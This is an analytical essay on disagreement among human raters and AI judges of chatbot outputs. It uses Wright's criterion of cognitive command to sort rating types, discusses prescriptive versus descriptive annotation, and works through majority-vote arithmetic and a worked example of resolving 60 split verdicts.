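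Even a consistent AI judge can be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 answers and agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967. When an AI judge's scores differ substantially from those of such a group, disagreement among the people is unlikely to be the main reason, although people who agree can still share a false belief.

AI judges also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 verdicts that a judge called Jev Noul got wrong on HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions. Three language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8 percent of the time, against a baseline of 27.5 percent. Agreement among AI judges is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

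An AI judge may agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still not recognise which items are contested. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether 90 AI answers broke specific rules, with two people judging each answer. They agreed 88.9 percent of the time (kappa 0.76), and an AI judge agreed with them almost as often, 86.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.71). But an AI judge could reach the same figure by misjudging clear cases and siding with one of the two people on hard ones. To find out whether this happened, researchers would have to check whether the judge disagrees with people on the same answers that people disagree about among themselves.

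How good a judge looks also depends on which group of humans developers use as the standard. All three of Jha's models agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The gap was smallest in the models least sensitive to order, and Jha doesn't know why the models agreed more with the crowdworkers.

Some researchers have built models that predict disagreement directly. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of likely scores instead of a single score, so that a wide range would indicate likely disagreement. On a measure of how well a model identifies contested pairs of answers, where guessing would score 0.5, ordinary reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49 and the new ones 0.55 to 0.65. For each item, *BayesJudge* (2026) similarly estimates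 how likely a tie is as well as which answer is better, without averaging away conflicting verdicts.

These methods are a modest improvement so far. A developer could use them to identify items likely to divide raters, but not to tell whether any of the raters are mistaken. If raters often split over whether vitamin D deficiency weakens bones, a model trained on their labels will mark that claim as contested, just as it would a joke that only some of them find funny.

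## Sorting disagreements between raters of AI outputs

To tell the claim about vitamin D from the joke, a developer has to consider what question the raters were answering. We can do this with Wright's criterion of cognitive command, by asking of each kind of rating whether we can know in advance that two opposed answers involve a cognitive shortcoming, apart from his exceptions. Wright wrote about food, comedy and morals, so the table extends his test to ratings of chatbots, and he might not accept all its verdicts.

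| What raters judge | Must one of two opposed raters have made a mistake? |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes |
| Factual accuracy | Yes, unless the claim is vague |
| Whether the answer followed an instruction | Yes, if the instruction is precise |
| Clarity | Yes, if the question specifies the readers |
| Humour | No |
| Tone | Usually not |
| Offensiveness | Philosophers would disagree |
| Overall preference | No, though the raters may also disagree about a fact |

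"No" means only that we can't infer a mistake from the disagreement. One of the raters may still have made one.

### From arithmetic to overall preference

MultiPref, a dataset that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied, includes the request "Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??". Suppose a chatbot answers 20, and one rater marks this correct and another marks it incorrect. If both read "s3v3n" as seven, one of them has made a mistake, and we know this before doing the sum. If the second rater thought the string was meaningless, they disagree about what the user typed, and one of them is wrong about that.

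Disagreements about factual accuracy also involve a mistake, though not necessarily carelessness. Wright counts ignorance as a shortcoming, so a rater may be mistaken only because she never learned when the Berlin Wall opened. The exception for vagueness matters more here than in arithmetic. The Wall stood for 28 years, and if a chatbot says "about thirty", a strict rater and a lenient one can give opposite labels without either being wrong about history. A rater who marks a claim "incorrect" because she couldn't confirm it has treated an unproved claim as a false one, though the form's designers are partly responsible if they gave her no "can't tell" option.

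Whether raters can settle if an answer followed an instruction depends on the instruction. If the user asked for fewer than 100 words, raters can count the words. "Keep it brief" is vague, and "make it funny" requires a judgement about humour. Another user in MultiPref asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. A rater who says that a plain list of ingredients meets this request is mistaken, but two people who know the poem well may disagree about whether a few invented words are enough.

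Clarity is a matter of fact once we know who the readers are. A physicist may find an explanation of Schrödinger's cat clear when a beginner doesn't, and there is no conflict if each speaks only for themselves. But we can test whether fourteen-year-olds would understand it. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) gave six raters a description of an imagined user, asked which of two answers to a coding request served that user better on clarity, tone and other qualities, and told them that correctness was not the criterion. The description narrows the question, but nobody can ask an imagined user what she found clear, so some disagreements may have no answer if the description is thin.

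Humour lacks cognitive command for the reasons Wright gave about comedy, and tone mostly lacks it too. Raters can be wrong about whether an answer contains slang, or miss its sarcasm, but two attentive people can disagree about whether a cheerful tone suits a question about tax. Coyne (2026) says in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that there is no objectively correct choice between an excited tone and a neutral one, and that a company may choose the tone it prefers. A rater can then be wrong about what the company wants, which is a matter of fact.

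Offensiveness is harder to classify. Coyne asks whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music, and thinks the answer depends on what the community believes. On this view, a rater can be wrong by misjudging her community. If the community is divided, the accurate answer is a percentage, which a rater can't give if she has to choose "yes" or "no".

A moral realist may reply that a remark is offensive if people ought to take offence at it, and that a whole community can be wrong about this. On this view, every case that isn't borderline has a right answer, so when two raters disagree about one, one of them is wrong. But to show that offensiveness has cognitive command, the realist also has to explain what the mistaken rater missed or misjudged, much as Wright's opponent had to explain how we detect funniness. Wright lists "some values of social propriety" with food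 and comedy among the subjects on which people ordinarily believe in faultless disagreement. If offensiveness belongs on that list, we can't conclude that a rater is mistaken just because two raters disagree.

Even someone who agrees with Wright should first check whether any raters are missing information. One rater may know that a word is an ethnic slur when another doesn't. Coyne mentions standpoint epistemology, the view that what people can know depends partly on their social position. It implies that outsiders often can't anticipate how a decision will harm others. So if raters from the group a remark targets find it offensive and the others don't, it would be premature to call this a difference of taste.

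An overall preference combines several of these judgements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a person's rating of an answer's correctness agrees almost perfectly with their rating of its overall quality. Two raters who prefer different answers may therefore be disagreeing about a fact. Coyne recommends collecting ratings separately for each quality and treating each in its own way. If the raters disagree about correctness, someone can check the facts. If they agree that one answer is more thorough and the other quicker to read, and differ only in which they value more, neither has made an obvious mistake.

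### Three ways to ask about a joke

The wording of the question can change what the raters disagree about. Suppose rater A says "yes" and rater B says "no" to each of three questions about the joke at the end of the chatbot's answer on the Berlin Wall.

If the raters are asked "Do you like it?", A reports that she likes the joke and B reports that he doesn't. Both reports can be true, so this isn't a disagreement by Kölbel's definition. Either report could still be false, for instance if A pressed the wrong button, but neither is evidence against the other.

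When the question is "Is it good?", A says the joke is good and B says it isn't. A contextualist may think they have answered the first question again in different words. On most other theories they contradict each other, but because humour lacks cognitive command, we can't infer that either has made a mistake. A rater might also answer according to someone else's taste, as John did when he called the merry-go-round fun because his son enjoyed it.

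If the question is "Would most users prefer it?", the raters are forecasting users' preferences. The developer can show a large sample of users the answer with and without the joke. If 70 percent prefer the version with the joke, B was wrong, even if the joke didn't amuse him. The question should specify which users. Otherwise A may be thinking of schoolchildren and B of historians, and both forecasts could be right.

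Coyne gives further examples of how wording matters. Raters who answer "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" provide evidence about other people's opinions, while raters who answer "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" recommend a policy. Two people could give the same answer to the first question and opposite answers to the second if only one of them thinks it is acceptable for a system to sometimes say offensive things.

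Many instructions don't make clear which kind of question raters are supposed to answer. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, it told raters to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that raters couldn't tell from this whether to apply the company's policy, their own standards or the community's, and suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters often agree so little. That is plausible, but he doesn't test it. An experiment on hate speech provides some evidence of how much instructions matter.

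### Replacing a question of taste with a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of running an annotation project. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, and the labels work like a detailed survey. A researcher studying how people's views of hate speech differ needs labels of this kind. In prescriptive annotation, the designers choose one view, write it into guidelines and ask raters to apply it whatever they think themselves. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to enforce its content policy.

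To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 people in the United Kingdom into three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the second question with only a short definition of hate speech as abusive content that targets a protected group or its members. The table gives each group's agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters.

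| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own opinions did, so asking about "criteria" made little difference without detailed guidelines. This isn't surprising, because people have to use their own judgement to decide whether a post is abusive. The researchers chose only posts that had split three earlier raters, so the low agreement figures probably exaggerate how much people disagree about ordinary posts.

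The detailed guidelines gave the prescriptive group a different question. If two people disagree about whether a post meets a written criterion, one of them has probably misread the post or the criterion, unless the criterion is vague or doesn't cover the case. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in prescriptive annotation as a sign that raters have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. But the high agreement doesn't show that the raters were right about which posts are hateful, because they could all agree that a post meets the criteria and still disagree about whether it is hateful.

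The same applies to the joke. If a rubric replaced "The closing joke is funny" with "The answer ends with a pun on the word 'wall'", raters would rarely disagree, but an answer could pass without amusing anybody. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* describes a similar case. UCLA researchers classifying violence on television concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

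A precise rule therefore moves the disagreement from the raters to the people who write the rule. Röttger and colleagues think written guidelines have the advantage of making the chosen view visible, so that others can challenge it. It also helps to know which rule each rater used. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record the guidelines they applied to each item. If one rater applied a rule against insults and another applied an exception for satire, the designers can see which rules conflict.

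Raters can also help write the guidelines. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people who disagree about an item explain their criteria to one another and then propose a guideline for similar cases. Such a guideline can prevent later disagreements, but it may be only a convention, so it doesn't show that anyone was wrong about the first item.

### Sixty split verdicts

An invented example shows how a developer might use these distinctions. Two raters compare pairs of chatbot answers and say which is better, and whether it is much or slightly better. They choose different answers in 60 pairs. The developer then removes pairs in three steps.

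| Step | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Show both raters the source | 22 | 38 |
| Repeat the comparison blind | 14 | 24 |
| Set aside near-ties | 8 | 16 |

The developer first looks for disagreements that depend on a fact by showing both raters the encyclopedia entry, the document the user asked the chatbot to summarise, or whatever else the answers should match. In 22 pairs, one rater sees that she missed an invented date or a false claim and changes her verdict. In Wright's terms, the raters had different information. The developer should ask these raters why they changed their verdicts, because some people give way when shown an official-looking document, even if it has no bearing on their reason for the original verdict.

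In the second step, the raters compare the remaining pairs again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier choices. In 14 pairs, at least one rater reverses their choice. Results like this are common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated 75 comparisons chose the same answer 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The figure was 73.9 percent when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better.

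*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored the same exchange at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the exchange, a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. The researchers think people often have no opinion about such an answer and give a number because the task requires one. Another rater scored a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers suggest the reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind. So when two raters disagree but their scores are this unstable, we don't have two settled opinions that conflict.

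The third step sets aside 8 pairs in which each rater consistently thought the output she preferred was only slightly better. These disagreements resemble the dispute about whether a man of 178 centimetres is tall, so we can't use them to judge whether the subject is a matter of taste.

In the remaining 16 pairs, both raters have seen the source, kept their verdicts and expressed a clear preference. These look like the disagreement about sushi, but they are only candidates for faultless disagreement because the procedure can miss several things.

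The raters may not disagree at all. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third telling the user what to do. Each will answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal that they understand it differently. The developer would have to ask them what they understood by "better". If their definitions differ, the developer should clarify the question before counting the pair as a difference of taste.

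One of the raters may also make the same mistake every time. She may always skip the last paragraph of a long answer, or assume out of prejudice that speakers of a certain dialect are less intelligent. Consulting the source won't correct her mistake if the source doesn't cover the point, and the source may itself be wrong.

Some unstable verdicts will also go undetected by chance. Suppose one rater has a firm preference and the other picks at random. The second rater has an even chance of picking the same answer again, so the repetition should miss about one such pair for every one it detects. If both pick at random, it should miss about one pair for every three it detects. So if guessing explains all 14 unstable pairs, the repetition probably missed between 5 and 14 others. Some will be among the 8 near-ties, but others may be among the 16. A third round would catch many of them.

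Even if the developer could rule out all these possibilities, an objectivist would still say that one rater in each pair is wrong about which answer is better, and the proof that no disagreement is faultless would still need a reply. Failing to find a mistake is evidence that neither rater made a procedural one, but no amount of checking the raters would show that neither opinion is false. The developer can reasonably stop looking for errors in the 16 pairs without taking a side on whether the disagreements are faultless.

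### What a majority vote can establish

Majority voting works well for factual questions. Suppose three raters independently check a date, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time, or about 94 percent with five such raters. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites as a reason for using a single label for objective facts. The theorem applies only if the raters are more often right than wrong and don't share their mistakes. If each has a 40 percent chance of being right, because the answer repeats a popular myth, a majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time.

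The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer, as do some procedures for resolving disagreements. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) covers only cases in which two advisers give a judge different answers and one of the two is correct. This procedure suits a dispute about vitamin D, but to use it on a joke, a developer would first have to decide whether the joke was funny, which is what the raters disagreed about.

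Now suppose that 60 percent of users like the joke and 40 percent don't, and that the raters are a random sample of users. With three raters, the majority label will be "funny" 64.8 percent of the time and "not funny" 35.2 percent of the time. Adding raters makes the label more likely to match the more popular opinion, but it still leaves out the opinion of the other 40 percent. With a thousand raters the label would almost certainly be "funny", and anyone who saw only the label couldn't tell this joke from one that everybody liked.

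Keeping only the items on which everyone agrees doesn't solve the problem either. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots apply a user's stated preferences only when appropriate, used three raters per item and kept only unanimous verdicts. It dropped cases such as an unusual formatting style that some raters found readable and others thought unsuitable for a formal message. This makes sense for a test that needs clear answers, but it removes many questions of taste and still leaves some in. If opinion is split 60 to 40, three random raters will agree 28 percent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³).

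For questions about what a community thinks, Coyne recommends recording the share of raters who give each answer. Developers can then compare a model's predictions with those shares. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, describes competitions that score models this way, for instance by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and observed shares. If 60 percent of raters call the joke funny, a model that predicts 100 percent is off by 0.4 on "funny" and 0.4 on "not funny", a distance of 0.8. A model that predicts 70 percent has a distance of 0.2. Both models would count as equally right if they were scored against the majority label.

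A model trained on every rater's label may still fail to reflect their disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained some reward models on the majority's choice and others on each rater's choice separately. Even the models trained on separate choices favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were split as when they agreed. Knowing that 60 percent of raters chose an answer is also less informative if some of them judge inconsistently. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a dataset about harmful requests, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of the requests. The more consistent raters tended to see more harm, but this doesn't show that they were right.

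A developer who can release only one version of the answer still has to decide whether to include the joke. Coyne notes that people often accept majority rule as a fair way to settle such decisions, even when they are outvoted. Such a vote gives the developer a reason to keep the joke, but no reason to think the other 40 percent misjudged it. It would therefore be a mistake to drop raters for disagreeing too often with the majority about jokes, though it may be sensible to drop those who keep getting dates wrong.
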